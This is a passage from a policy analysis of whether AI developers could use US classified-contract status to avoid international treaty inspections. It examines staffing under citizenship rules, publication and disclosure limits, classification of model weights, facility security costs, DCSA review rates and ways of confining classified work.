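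The leading developers don't appear to publish how many of their researchers are non-citizens. This is a serious gap in the deterrence argument, because how much the citizenship rule would burden a developer depends on that number. A company-wide share wouldn't be enough, because non-citizens might be much more common on the teams that train models than in sales or legal departments.

Naturalized citizens may still find the process harder than US-born citizens do. Officials consider an applicant's foreign relatives and financial ties, and people who grew up abroad often have more of these. This could lead to a longer investigation or, in some cases, a refusal. But officials judge each applicant individually, and many naturalized citizens hold clearances.

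### How many people a company would shut out

An obvious objection to the deterrence argument is that only the people on the classified work need clearances. An imaginary company with 4,000 employees, of whom 1,400 (35%) are non-citizens and 2,600 are citizens, shows how much difference this makes. The 35% is an assumption chosen for clear arithmetic, not an estimate for any real developer.

If non-citizens are spread evenly across the company and none gets a limited access authorization, the numbers are as follows:

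| Share of jobs that are classified | Classified jobs | Non-citizens who must leave those jobs | As a share of all staff |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 80 | 28 | 0.7% |
| 25% | 1,000 | 350 | 8.75% |
| 100% | 4,000 | 1,400 | 35% |

With 2% of its jobs classified, the company has to move 28 people to other work and replace them with citizens. It has 2,600 citizens to choose from, so it shouldn't need to dismiss anyone. At the refusal rate the 98% figure implies, about two of the 80 people it put forward would be refused clearance, and it could easily replace them.

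At 25%, the company still has enough citizens in total, but moving 350 people would be very disruptive. The citizens who are free to move may not have the right skills. A lawyer, for example, can't take over from a researcher who designs training runs. If the classified quarter included the company's main research teams, and 60% of the people in them were non-citizens, the company would have to move 600 people rather than 350.

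If every job were classified, the company couldn't function in its present form, because it would have only 2,600 citizens to fill 4,000 jobs and no work for its other 1,400 employees. Few developers would accept that to avoid inspection.

The table counts jobs, so it leaves out some other difficulties. A manager who isn't a citizen can't review her team's classified work. Researchers on the classified project can't ask a non-citizen colleague for help if doing so would reveal classified details. The company can probably work around these limits when 80 people are involved, but with 1,000 they would interfere with the way researchers normally share ideas.

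So the objection is mostly right about a small classified contract. The citizenship rule would strongly deter a developer that had to classify most of its work to keep inspectors out, but not one that had to classify only 80 jobs.

The number of people the company must reassign depends on how much of the data centre the treaty closes to inspectors. If 80 classified jobs are enough to close the whole data centre, the company can hide its commercial training runs there and reassign 28 people. If the treaty closes only the rooms where classified work takes place, the company would have to move the training runs and the people who work on them into those rooms. It would then have to take many more non-citizen researchers off the work it most wanted to hide.

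### When the government objects to foreign staff anyway

The table is based on the assumption that the government cares only about the people who do classified work. Two events involving Anthropic in 2026 suggest that this assumption may be too optimistic.

In March, the Pentagon said in a court declaration that Anthropic's foreign staff were a risk. The clearance rules allow a company to have foreign employees, and the imaginary company could comply by reassigning 28 people. But if the Pentagon regarded all 1,400 of the company's non-citizens as a risk, reassigning 28 of them wouldn't resolve its concern. It might decline to sponsor the company or award it a contract, and the company would then have to choose between its foreign staff and its classified work.

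The declaration is one side's evidence in a court dispute, so it shows what the Pentagon was prepared to argue rather than what it requires of every contractor. But in Memorandum 11, the White House told the armed forces to adopt the best available models quickly, which the Pentagon can't easily do if it insists on developers with no foreign researchers.

The second event affected people well beyond a classified team. From 12 to 30 June, a Commerce Department directive barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from two AI models. The directive was an export control, which the government can impose without classifying anything, even on a company that has never held a facility clearance. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when that person is in the United States.

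If a similar directive covered the main models of the imaginary company, it would shut out up to 1,400 people at once, even if none of the company's work was classified. That makes the June directive the closest real example of the last row of the table. But it lasted less than three weeks, which is too short to show how a permanent restriction would affect a developer. Researchers might put up with three weeks away from a model but resign if the ban had no end date. The directive also covered only two models, so we can't infer from it what would happen if foreign staff lost access to all of a developer's research.

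The directive weakens the deterrence argument in one respect. A developer might avoid classified work to protect its foreign researchers, but the directive shows that staying unclassified wouldn't guarantee them access to its models. The more readily the government restricts foreign staff through export controls, the less a developer gains by staying unclassified. For a developer already under strict export controls, classified status might add little further restriction.

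Export controls could also affect inspections directly, since many inspectors under an international agreement would be foreign nationals. If a directive like the one in June were in force, it might keep them from accessing a developer's models even if the developer had no classified contract, unless the treaty or American law made an exception for them.

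## Limits on publishing research and releasing products

A developer that takes on classified work gives up some control over what it publishes and sells. Its employees sign secrecy agreements, its contracts restrict what it can disclose, and new work that draws on classified information becomes classified too. Laws on patents and nuclear weapons can also impose secrecy on companies that have never had a government contract.

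These limits would deter a developer from using classified work to avoid inspection only if they affected products and research it cares about. Most apply only to particular information, so a developer can often keep selling a model to the public while the government uses a copy for classified work.

### What employees can publish

Before an employee sees classified information, she signs a nondisclosure agreement that binds her for life unless the government releases her in writing. The agreement covers only classified information, so she can still publish her other research. If she isn't sure whether something is classified, she must ask an authorized official before disclosing it.

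People who see certain intelligence information sign a stricter agreement. If they write anything that might contain or draw on that intelligence, they must submit it to the government for prepublication review before showing it to anyone who isn't authorized to see it. The agency has up to 30 working days to respond.

Courts enforce these promises. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit his writing for review, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded his profits to the government, even though the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information.

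A six-week delay could matter to a researcher racing another team to publish. But in the imaginary company with 4,000 employees and 80 classified jobs, the other 3,920 employees would sign neither agreement. The company could also give the classified jobs to engineers who rarely publish.

### What a company can disclose about its contracts

Under section 117.15 of the manual, as published in the eCFR, a company itself needs government approval before it publicly releases even unclassified information about a classified contract. This applies to sales brochures and shareholder reports as well as research papers.

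Unless the agency forbids it, the company can, without approval, announce that it has won the contract, describe the work in general terms, and usually give the contract's value. A developer could therefore tell investors that it has a $200 million contract to adapt its model for army logistics, but it would need approval to publish the model's test results.

The defence department can restrict disclosure further with a standard clause from DFARS, its supplement to the federal purchasing rules. *Disclosure of Information* (2016) bars a contractor from releasing unclassified information about the contract or any related programme to anyone outside its organization. The contractor can release the information if the contracting officer approves in writing, if the information was already public, or if the officer has determined in writing that it comes from fundamental research involving no sensitive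 defence information. The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the planned release. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's reply and no end date for the restriction. Subcontractors are under a similar restriction and must send requests through the main contractor.

This clause can apply to a company that does no classified work. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (1992), officials use it when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that may be too sensitive for public release. A developer with ordinary defence contracts may already be used to asking permission before it publishes, so classified work would add less to its burden.

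The clause could also affect inspections, since a foreign inspector is outside the contractor's organization. Even if nothing in a contract were classified, the developer would need the officer's approval to give inspectors its records of the work. Records of a commercial training run should fall outside the clause, but "any program related to this contract" is vague. If the developer and the government both wanted to keep inspectors away from a training run, they could try to argue that it was part of a related program.

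### How new material becomes classified

Under derivative classification, anyone at a cleared company who incorporates, paraphrases or restates classified information, or puts it into a new form, must give the new material the same classification as the source. Suppose an engineer reads in a Secret report that a certain radar can detect aircraft 300 kilometres away, and includes that distance in a test plan for an AI model. Her plan is now Secret, although no official has looked at it.

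If her plan draws on several classified sources, it stays secret for as long as the source with the longest secrecy period. If the classified part is small, she should put it in a separate addendum if she can, so that colleagues without clearances can read the rest.

The official who first classifies information normally sets a date or event that ends its secrecy. Under Executive Order 13526, the date is often ten years away and can be 25, or longer for some information. Once the date arrives, the company must still ask the agency whether the information is declassified, and then get separate approval before publishing it.

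Companies must keep protecting classified information even after it appears in the press, until the agency tells them otherwise. If a newspaper revealed a classified training method, a developer's cleared staff might be unable to discuss it while its rivals could do so freely.

A company's independent discoveries are less likely to be classified. If a cleared company produces something outside a classified contract and believes it may be classified, it must protect the material and send it to the interested agency for a decision. But the agency can classify the material only if it incorporates classified information that the company had already seen and has the required connection to the government. The agency could not classify a training method that a developer invented with its own money and without using classified information.

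If someone has spent a year reading classified information, it may be hard to prove that their ideas owe nothing to it. This gives a developer good reason to keep its leading commercial researchers off classified projects. A company can dispute a classification it thinks is wrong, but if the agency doesn't respond, the company must wait 120 days before it can appeal to an outside panel. It must keep the information secret in the meantime.

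### Secrecy without a government contract

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office withholds a patent and orders the applicant to keep the invention secret if a defence agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. An order normally lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. Roughly 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, many of them renewals of older ones.

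The government can issue secrecy orders for inventions it neither paid for nor owns, although the inventor can claim compensation. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) traces this kind of power to a 1917 law that let the patent commissioner keep certain privately developed patents secret. A developer can largely avoid these orders by keeping its training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents on them.

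Nuclear weapons data is harder to avoid. It is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it is created until the government declassifies it. The Atomic Energy Act calls it Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to generate energy.

A developer might produce Restricted Data while testing whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. If the model gave a useful answer about bomb design, the developer might have to keep that answer secret, even without a facility clearance. But the Atomic Energy Act wouldn't make the developer's general training methods secret, because they aren't data about nuclear weapons or materials.

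Refusing classified work would not exempt a developer from either law, so neither law does much to deter developers from accepting such work.

### What happens to the model

The effect on a developer's products depends on how classified information is used with the model. In each of the imaginary cases below, a developer sells a general-purpose model to banks, hospitals and the public.

#### A commercial model on a classified network

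The army installs a copy of the model on a Secret network, where analysts use it to summarize reports. Nobody trains the model further. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, contain no classified information, and copying them onto the network doesn't change the original.

The developer can therefore still sell the original, publish research about it and demonstrate it to customers. It can't show customers the analysts' questions or the model's replies, or use them to improve the commercial version. It would probably need permission to advertise how well the model performed for the army. These are minor losses for a company with millions of other users.

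#### A model fine-tuned on classified data

An intelligence agency wants the model to recognize missile launchers from written descriptions. The developer fine-tunes a copy (trains it further) on several thousand Secret reports, which changes the copy's weights.

It isn't obvious whether the new weights are classified. Nobody can read the reports by inspecting the weights, but a model can sometimes repeat passages or reveal facts from its training data. One could argue that the weights contain the reports in a new form, which would make them derivatively classified. The manual's rules on derivative classification don't mention model weights and leave the final decision to the agency that awarded the contract. The developer should expect the agency to treat the weights as Secret, at least until someone can show that the model doesn't reveal the reports' contents.

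If the fine-tuned model's weights are Secret, the developer can't sell that model to ordinary customers or let them try it. Other agencies and cleared contractors might be able to use it, but the agency that controls the information may have to approve this. The developer could still publish a general paper on fine-tuning if the technique was unclassified and the paper passed review. It could also keep selling the original model, which wasn't trained on the reports.

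When the contract ends, the developer must return whatever the government supplied and hand over any work it still owes. It can normally keep copies of classified material for two years. To keep them longer, it has to give a reason, for example that they contain its proprietary data or would help its own research. If the agency refuses, the developer must destroy the classified material it received or produced, which could include the fine-tuned weights. Losing this material would be frustrating, but the government would have paid for the work.

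An accident could be much more expensive. If some of the Secret reports got into the training data for the next commercial model, the developer might have to stop selling that model. A company that distributes classified material without the proper markings must find out whether everyone who has it is cleared, and report the breach if anyone isn't. A developer that had put the weights online for anyone to download could not trace every copy. The same risk would arise if the developer trained a commercial model on answers from the fine-tuned one.

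#### A model whose training method is classified

Suppose a developer works with an agency, under a classified contract, on a method that halves the computation needed to train a model, and the agency classifies the method. The developer can't publish it, explain it to customers or discuss it with employees without security clearances. It also can't run the method on its ordinary computers, which aren't approved for classified work.

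Whether the developer could sell a model trained this way would depend on how much the model revealed about the method. If an expert could work out the method by studying the weights, the agency might forbid their release but still allow customers to send questions to the model over the internet. If an expert could work it out even from the model's answers, the developer might have no commercial product.

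This would seriously harm the developer if its best models depended on the method. A developer that foresaw the problem would try to invent the method independently, with its own money, and keep it out of any classified contract.

The classified method would also give the government its strongest reason to turn inspectors away. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require a government to hand over the training code before a monitored run, and in this case the code would contain the classified method. The manual forbids a company from disclosing classified information to foreign persons unless the contract provides for it and the responsible agency authorizes it in writing.

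A developer that wanted to hide its commercial training runs might have to accept limits like these if the treaty excluded only classified information. If the treaty excluded whole sites, the developer could hide the runs without accepting these limits by running a copy of its commercial model on a Secret computer at the same site.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Some people want the government to keep private AI research secret even when it is unrelated to a government contract. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposed grading models by risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose information and carry out safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. High-risk models and the methods for building them would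 be state secrets, and the people working on them would need clearances. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, thinks this is justified because Chinese intelligence services could steal research from poorly protected American companies.

Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has the authority to classify private AI research, so Congress would have to pass a new law. The Supreme Court has required agencies to show clear authorization from Congress before they take measures of great economic and political importance. It has also told courts to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of their own powers. Mark and Scher considered whether the president could use the Defense Production Act instead, but that law is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict research.

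A new law might still violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. An order that stops someone from publishing is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people.

The government failed to meet this standard in 1971, when it tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, it persuaded a district court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how to make a hydrogen bomb. But a newspaper then published similar information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it.

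Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks from AI would meet the standard without hard evidence. They wrote this in September 2025, and a court would consider the evidence available when a case arose.

Mark and Scher also expect the First Amendment to protect some parts of AI development more than others. Researchers write training algorithms in a form that others can read and discuss, so courts would probably treat the algorithms as speech, though they might give a company's algorithms less protection than a university's. Weights are more like instructions to a machine, and Mark and Scher think they are probably not protected. The government might therefore find it easier to stop a developer from releasing a model than to stop a researcher from explaining how she trained it.

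A developer that had volunteered for classified work could get little help from these protections. Its cleared employees would have promised to keep the government's secrets, and Snepp's case suggests that courts would enforce those promises.

Secrecy could also slow research, because people who can't see each other's results repeat work and miss mistakes. Mark and Scher cite an example from a history of American nuclear secrecy. During the Second World War, scientists in the United States withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had measured graphite incorrectly and rejected it. Without a published result to compare with theirs, they didn't catch the mistake and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it for their key experiments.

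The secrecy helped the United States by depriving the Germans of a useful result. A developer that cut its researchers off from the rest of the field would risk making the same kind of mistake as the Germans. In 1954 Congress wrote that "free interchange of ideas and criticism" was essential to scientific and industrial progress. It is uncertain how much classification would slow AI research, partly because leading developers already hide many of their methods from one another.

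If Congress classified the most advanced AI research, developers could no longer escape these limits by avoiding government contracts, and foreign inspectors would face a new obstacle. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 generally barred the United States from sharing Restricted Data with other nations until effective international safeguards existed. Under the same rule for AI, inspectors might need classified research to make the safeguards effective but be unable to get it until the safeguards were in place. Congress could avoid this by making an exception for inspections. The Act already allows the government to declassify nuclear data to help verify arms control treaties.

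### Which developers have the most to lose

Limits on publishing would do the most harm to a developer that lets anyone download its models' weights. Such a company might also attract researchers by allowing them to publish. If its next model depended on a classified method, the company might be unable to release it, and some of those researchers would probably leave. The company would have good reason to turn down a classified contract, even one that kept inspectors out.

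Other leading developers already withhold many details of their work. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, architecture and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that it considered strategically important. A rule against publishing such details would be only a small burden on these companies, because they were already choosing to withhold them.

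AI companies need to sell their products, so a ban on selling their main models would hurt them badly. But they can usually avoid such a ban by keeping classified data and methods out of those models. Their customers pay to use a model on the company's computers, so they don't need to know how it works or have a copy of its weights.

A developer can also benefit from a model that it never sells. OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-4 for programming, sales and customer support when the company released it, seven months after finishing its training in August 2022. This case is old, and OpenAI spent much of those seven months testing the model, so it doesn't show how heavily companies rely on unreleased models now.

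If a developer kept its most capable model in-house and used it to design the next one, a ban on selling or publishing that model would do it little harm. The developer would still have to get security clearances for any staff who worked with classified information. Independent researchers couldn't test the model, so inspectors would have more reason to want access to it.

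## Government control of buildings and computers, and what it costs

A company that keeps classified material on its own premises must follow government rules on how it builds its rooms and runs its computers. A developer whose staff do all their classified work at an air force base avoids most of these rules. They would apply if the developer brought classified work into its own data centre, which it might have to do to avoid inspection if the treaty exempted only sites that hold classified material.

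### Rooms and alarms

DCSA has to approve a company's storage before the company can keep anything classified, but a government-approved safe is enough for a few Secret documents. *§ 2001.43 Storage* in the Code of Federal Regulations also allows a vault or an open storage area, a secured room where classified material can stay out overnight.

Racks of servers won't fit in a safe, so a developer would normally need an open storage area for computers that hold classified data. Open storage areas have replaced "closed areas" in industry, according to DCSA's *Open Storage Approval Checklist*, though the eCFR still defines the older term.

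The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2001.53 Open storage areas* sets minimum construction standards. The walls, floor and ceiling must be permanent, attached to one another, and built so that any break-in leaves visible damage. Doors must be solid, and the entrance must have an approved combination lock. The company must cover any window through which someone could watch classified work, and strengthen windows within 18 feet of the ground. Vents and ducts larger than 96 square inches need bars, grilles, sound baffles or an alarm.

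An open storage area for Secret information needs an alarm or a check by a cleared employee every four hours. If it has an alarm, somebody must respond within 30 minutes. An area for Top Secret information must have an alarm, and somebody must respond within 15 minutes, or within five if the room has no outer layers of protection, such as fences and guards.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information* requires DCSA to approve the alarm system before a certified company installs it. The people who monitor it need Secret clearances, and an American citizen must supervise them continuously. Responders must meet the required response time in 80% of cases. If they find damage and no cleared team arrives within an hour, DCSA must receive a report by the end of the next business day.

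The company also has to stop people from carrying classified material in or out without permission. It can search people at random, but only in buildings or areas where classified work takes place.

Some intelligence information needs a stricter kind of room, a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), governed by Intelligence Community Directive 705. A designated official must accredit a SCIF before anyone stores, processes or discusses the information there. The standards include soundproofing, so that people outside can't follow a conversation, and controls on phones and other portable electronics. DCSA may also use the directive's criteria when deciding whether to approve an alarm for an ordinary classified room.

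### Computers and staff

A company with a secure room still needs approval to run classified jobs on the computers inside it. According to DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*, the agency must assess and authorize each computer system before it processes classified information. The company documents the system's security controls, and a DCSA specialist reviews them. The company must then keep assessing risks and fixing weaknesses for as long as it uses the system. DCSA is responsible for about 6,000 of these systems.

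To connect its system to a government classified network, the company needs a further agreement with the officials who run it. Connecting to the defence department's network also makes the company subject to inspections of its readiness for cyberattacks.

A developer would therefore need DCSA's authorization before moving a Secret job onto its commercial chips, even if they were idle. It would also need an employee with the clearance and technical skills to manage the system's security.

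The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures* also requires the company to run an insider threat programme, which gathers signs that an employee might leak or steal information. DCSA's *Insider Threat* lists the minimum requirements, including training for cleared employees and the ability to collect relevant information from across the company. If the government investigates an employee, the company must hand over personnel files and security records on request and provide somewhere for private interviews.

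Cleared employees must report their foreign travel, including holidays. Researchers who often visit family abroad may find this more annoying than any of the building security rules. The company must inspect its own security programme at least once a year, and the senior manager must certify in writing that it has done so and corrected any problems.

### Applying the rules to a large data centre

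The construction standards set no maximum size for an open storage area and have no special provisions for data centres, so in principle a developer could turn a hall full of AI chips into an open storage area. But the standards suit an office with a few cabinets better than a building that needs enormous amounts of cooling.

Even a duct ten inches square exceeds the 96-square-inch limit, so a developer might have to protect many openings without blocking the air that cools its chips. Many data centres also run cables and air beneath a raised floor. Contractors must have procedures to ensure the structural integrity of raised floors and false ceilings in open storage areas, which could take a lot of work in a hall the size of a football pitch.

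Maintenance would be harder too. Chips and drives fail often in a large cluster, and a developer couldn't return a drive that held Secret data to the manufacturer for a refund. Visiting technicians would need clearances or would have to be kept from seeing classified information.

Other rules would be easier to meet. A data centre that runs around the clock doesn't need end-of-day security checks. It probably already has guards, cameras and locked doors, because developers have their own reasons to protect their chips and models.

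The amount of work would depend on how much of the building the developer had to convert. Suppose a data centre has ten halls, and a developer with a small Secret contract secures a single room in one of them. If the treaty barred inspectors from the entire site, that room would be enough to shield a commercial training run spread across all ten halls. If the treaty barred them only from rooms approved for classified material, the developer would have to convert all ten halls and the network that joins them. It would also need enough genuine classified work to persuade DCSA to approve them.

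No published study appears to estimate what a conversion on that scale would cost or how long DCSA would take to authorize it. Any claim that the building rules would deter a leading developer is therefore an extrapolation from much smaller sites.

### What companies spend on security

The last official estimate of what American companies spend to protect classified information is for fiscal 2017. The Information Security Oversight Office included it in that year's report to the president, then suspended the survey it was based on, pending a better method.

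The defence department reused the 2017 figures in December 2020, in a cost analysis that accompanied the eCFR version of the manual. The central estimate was $1.413 billion, and the department was 95% confident that the true total was below $1.486 billion. The estimate covers the 3,658 facilities that had approval to store classified material, of which 1,038 answered the survey. The department had no figures for the other 8,000 or more cleared facilities.

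The averages vary a great deal with the size of the business:

| Facilities approved to store classified material | Average security cost, fiscal 2017 |
|---|---:|
| Small businesses | $133,612 |
| Other businesses, excluding the largest facilities | $432,312 |
| Other businesses, including the largest facilities | $864,662 |
| The largest facilities alone | about $4.8 million |

Most of this money pays for staff. The survey asked companies to add up their spending on security employees and estimate what share of their total security costs it made up. The totals therefore depend partly on guesswork. Wages have also risen since 2017.

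Even so, $4.8 million is a small sum for a leading AI developer. At 2025 prices it would buy roughly 150 Nvidia H100 chips, and the largest training clusters contain many thousands. If protecting a developer's classified work cost about as much as protecting a large defence contractor's, the expense would hardly affect the developer's decision about whether to use such work to avoid inspection.

The comparison could be misleading, though, because the survey measured the yearly cost of running existing defence sites, not the cost of building a secure room. The government doesn't appear to publish a standard price for building one. The price would vary with the room's size, the level of classification and the condition of the building.

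If security rules added a hypothetical 5% to the cost of a $2 billion data centre, the developer would pay an extra $100 million, about twenty times what one of the largest defence sites spent on security in 2017. The 2017 averages are therefore a fair guide to the cost of a small classified unit, but not to whether a developer could afford to secure its main training site.

Rule changes have been cheap by comparison. The department estimated that the 2020 version of the manual would cost companies another $10.52 million a year, or about $850 for each of roughly 12,400 cleared facilities. One of the larger costs was the time employees with Secret clearances would spend reporting an estimated 483,681 foreign trips a year, at half an hour each.

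### Who pays

The firm bears only some of the costs of classified status, because the government pays to process the company's facility clearance and to investigate its employees. The second premise of the deterrence argument, that these costs fall on the firm, is therefore only partly true.

The company pays for its own compliance, including security staff, alarms and building work. Its security agreement with DCSA doesn't commit the government to reimbursing these costs, but its contracts may allow it to charge for security if the agency that awarded them agrees. Federal purchasing rules generally let contractors recover security costs that are reasonable and attributable to the contract.

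How much a developer recovers depends on the type of contract. Suppose it spends $6 million on a secure room for a three-year army project. Under a contract that reimburses its costs, it could charge the army for the room as the room loses value. Under a fixed-price contract, it would have to include the expense in its bid. If it underestimated the expense, it would bear the difference, unless the government changed the security requirements after signing.

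A developer with a model that the army badly wants could probably charge enough to cover the cost of the secure room, while one competing with several similar companies might have to absorb some of that cost to win the contract. Either way, taxpayers could pay for part of what the developer needs to keep inspectors out.

Charging the army for work that the contract didn't require would be much harder. If the army's project needed one room and the developer secured ten halls to hide its commercial training, the developer should expect to pay for the extra space itself. So a developer would pay the most if it had to extend its classified area well beyond its classified work.

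### How often the government checks

Security reviews are the part of the system most like a treaty inspection, and on paper they are a serious intrusion. DCSA usually gives notice of a review but can arrive unannounced. Its reviewers may examine employees and all areas and containers under the company's control, including rooms where no one does classified work. A company that refuses to take part can't keep its clearance.

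In practice, DCSA doesn't have enough people to review most companies on schedule. GAO published an 18-month audit of this work in April 2026. The audit drew on DCSA's records for fiscal 2021 to 2025, interviews with officials and industry representatives, and 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff.

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities. Under defence department guidance, it should generally review a facility every 12 months if the facility holds classified material or operates under an agreement to limit foreign influence, and every 18 months otherwise. It completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal 2025. If it spread reviews evenly at that rate, it would reach each facility about once every 2.7 years. According to GAO, DCSA carries out less than 40% of required inspections.

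DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security in fiscal 2025, including 329 in the field, or one field employee for every 38 facilities. It spent $163.2 million on the work, up from $102.8 million two years earlier, though some of the increase went to developing a new computer system. In 2023, DCSA asked the defence department for hundreds more reviewers and specialists. By September 2025, the department had not acted on any of DCSA's proposals, and officials said the request lacked supporting data.

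Companies can keep their clearances through long gaps between reviews. In fiscal 2021, during the pandemic, DCSA completed only 49 reviews and monitored companies remotely instead.

DCSA officials told GAO that for each year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses. Some of these may be old mistakes that have piled up, but the pattern also suggests that companies take less care when nobody is checking. Several regional staff complained about careless self-inspections. One said that when asked about its insider threat programme, a company with five employees replied, "Well, we look at each other and that's it."

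Most of the 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025 involved classified information that had ended up on an unclassified computer system. Companies reported most of the violations themselves, which suggests that many take the rules seriously. But the total therefore depends heavily on companies' honesty, and there could be many more violations that DCSA never heard about.

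As of September 2025, companies also had yet to fix 1,032 weaknesses that reviewers had found. About 22% concerned security procedures, 20% training and briefings, and 11% computer security. DCSA had found about 78% of the weaknesses within the previous 90 days, so most companies had not left them unfixed for years.

The focus groups are weaker evidence than the records, because staff have an interest in saying their agency needs more people. But the number of completed reviews supports their complaint.

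The defence department accepted GAO's recommendations. In August 2026 it told GAO that it had reassigned some DCSA staff to industrial security and that, by the end of September 2027, it would revise the timetable for reviews according to risk. These changes could lead to more reviews of important sites, but the department could also meet its targets by requiring fewer reviews elsewhere.

DCSA would probably review a leading AI developer more often than once every 2.7 years, the average gap between reviews. It gives priority to companies that work on technologies foreign governments are trying to steal, and to those with foreign owners or investors. A data centre full of advanced AI chips would probably rank near the top of its list.

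Most companies, though, are reviewed so lightly that government control is less of a burden than the manual suggests. They still have to pay for approved rooms and computers before they can start classified work, but light review means less disruption afterwards. A company willing to skimp on training, record-keeping and self-inspections could also save money for a year or two before anyone noticed.

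### Why a security review can't replace a treaty inspection

American officials from DCSA inspect a company's site to find out whether it is protecting classified information. They have no duty to check whether the company is obeying an international agreement on AI, so their reviews are not a substitute for foreign inspections.

The differences are clearest beside the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues:

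| | DCSA security review | Inspection under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect classified information | Enforce limits on AI chips and training |
| Who inspects | American officials | Inspectors from several countries, including the United States and China |
| What they examine | Storage, computer security, staff access and training | Chips, training code and data, and computing jobs |
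| How often | Every 12 or 18 months on paper | Continuous monitoring, plus short-notice visits |
| Penalty for the company | Loss of its clearance or new classified contracts | An order to switch off its chips |

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 10²⁵ computing operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty, in a hall that DCSA has approved for Secret work. A reviewer tests the alarm, checks who has access and confirms that the computers are authorized. Everything is in order, so the developer gets a good security rating. The reviewer has no reason to count the chips or calculate how much training has been run on them.

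Good security could even make the violation harder to discover. Fewer employees would know about the training run, and their secrecy agreements might stop them from telling a foreign inspector. Staff in the developer's insider threat programme would be looking for anyone who tried.

Even a reviewer who noticed the run might not be able to tell anyone outside the government. DCSA is part of the defence department, which could be the developer's customer and might want the model. If the department had approved the project, the reviewer would be reporting to an organization that already knew about it.

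The United States could have DCSA, or another agency with cleared staff, also check compliance with the treaty. Its officials could enter classified rooms, count chips and examine training records, then give foreign inspectors a summary that leaves out the secrets. But they would need new legal powers and technical training, and DCSA is already short of people. China would also have to trust American officials to report violations by an American company, and the main reason for having international inspectors is that governments don't trust one another that much.

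A developer that mainly dislikes having strangers in its building would gain little by taking classified work to avoid international inspection, since DCSA's reviewers can search more or less anywhere they like. The gain would be much larger for a developer that wants to hide a forbidden training run or keep its methods from a Chinese inspector. DCSA's reviewers check security, whereas international inspectors might shut down the developer's chips.

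If the treaty closed only classified rooms to inspectors, the developer would have DCSA's reviewers in those rooms and treaty inspectors everywhere else. It would bear the burden of both and still have to reveal its commercial training. Classified status would then be a much less attractive way to avoid inspection, even if DCSA's reviewers rarely came.

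## How firms confine classified work to a small part of the business

The main objection to the deterrence argument is that most of the costs fall only on the classified part of a company, so a developer can limit them by keeping that part small.

Companies commonly confine classified work in four ways. A company can set up a separate subsidiary, wall off a unit inside its own premises, deliver its model through another company's approved cloud, or do all its classified work at government sites. AI developers already use the last two.

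### A cleared subsidiary

The developer first incorporates an American subsidiary that works only for the government. Fletcher, in a primer for the law firm Cooley, notes that some businesses choose this structure and design the subsidiary around classified work from the start. A sponsor then requests a facility clearance for the subsidiary rather than for the developer. Fletcher says processing typically takes three to six months, or up to a year longer if the government has to deal with foreign influence.

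Next, DCSA decides whether the developer, as the parent company, needs a clearance too. If the developer doesn't need one, its board passes a resolution that formally excludes the developer from the subsidiary's classified information. The subsidiary then hires cleared staff, finds its own premises and licenses the developer's model. The developer's researchers, publications and data centres stay outside the clearance system.

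The separation has some drawbacks. The subsidiary must still disclose its full chain of ownership, including every shareholder with 5% or more, so the developer can't use the separation to hide a foreign investor. The developer's executives can't examine the subsidiary's classified work. And the subsidiary would have to hire or contract with a commercial researcher before she could help with a classified problem.

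### A classified enclave

A classified enclave is the staff, rooms and computers that a mostly commercial firm keeps separate for its classified work. In this arrangement, the developer itself holds the facility clearance.

The developer first works out which parts of a contract require classified information. Testing a general document-summarizing tool on Secret reports would, for example, but writing the tool might not. The developer then assigns cleared employees to the classified tasks and gets DCSA's approval for a room and a computer system, which it keeps off its ordinary network. The employees bring a copy of the commercial model into the room and work on it there. They need permission to take anything classified out.

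Everyone else in the building can carry on as usual. Of the four methods, the enclave is the most likely to put classified material inside a developer's own data centre, so it is the most useful to a developer that wants to keep inspectors out.

### A partner's cloud

A developer doesn't have to build anything if a cloud provider already has data centres that the government has approved for classified work. The developer gives the provider a copy of the model's weights, and the provider's cleared staff install it. Users at a government agency then send the model questions over a classified network. The agency might pay the provider, which passes on a share to the developer.

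The provider bears most of the burden of securing the building and the computers. The developer needs cleared staff only if its own people have to see the government's data, for example to find out why the model keeps misreading a certain kind of report. If they never see the data, the developer may not need a facility clearance. But without a clearance, it has no classified status to cite when refusing inspection, unless the treaty protects suppliers that hold no clearance.

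### Work at government sites

The last method is to send the model, the people or both to a government site, as the imaginary software company did with its 20 cleared employees. The company's own offices then count as an access-elsewhere facility.

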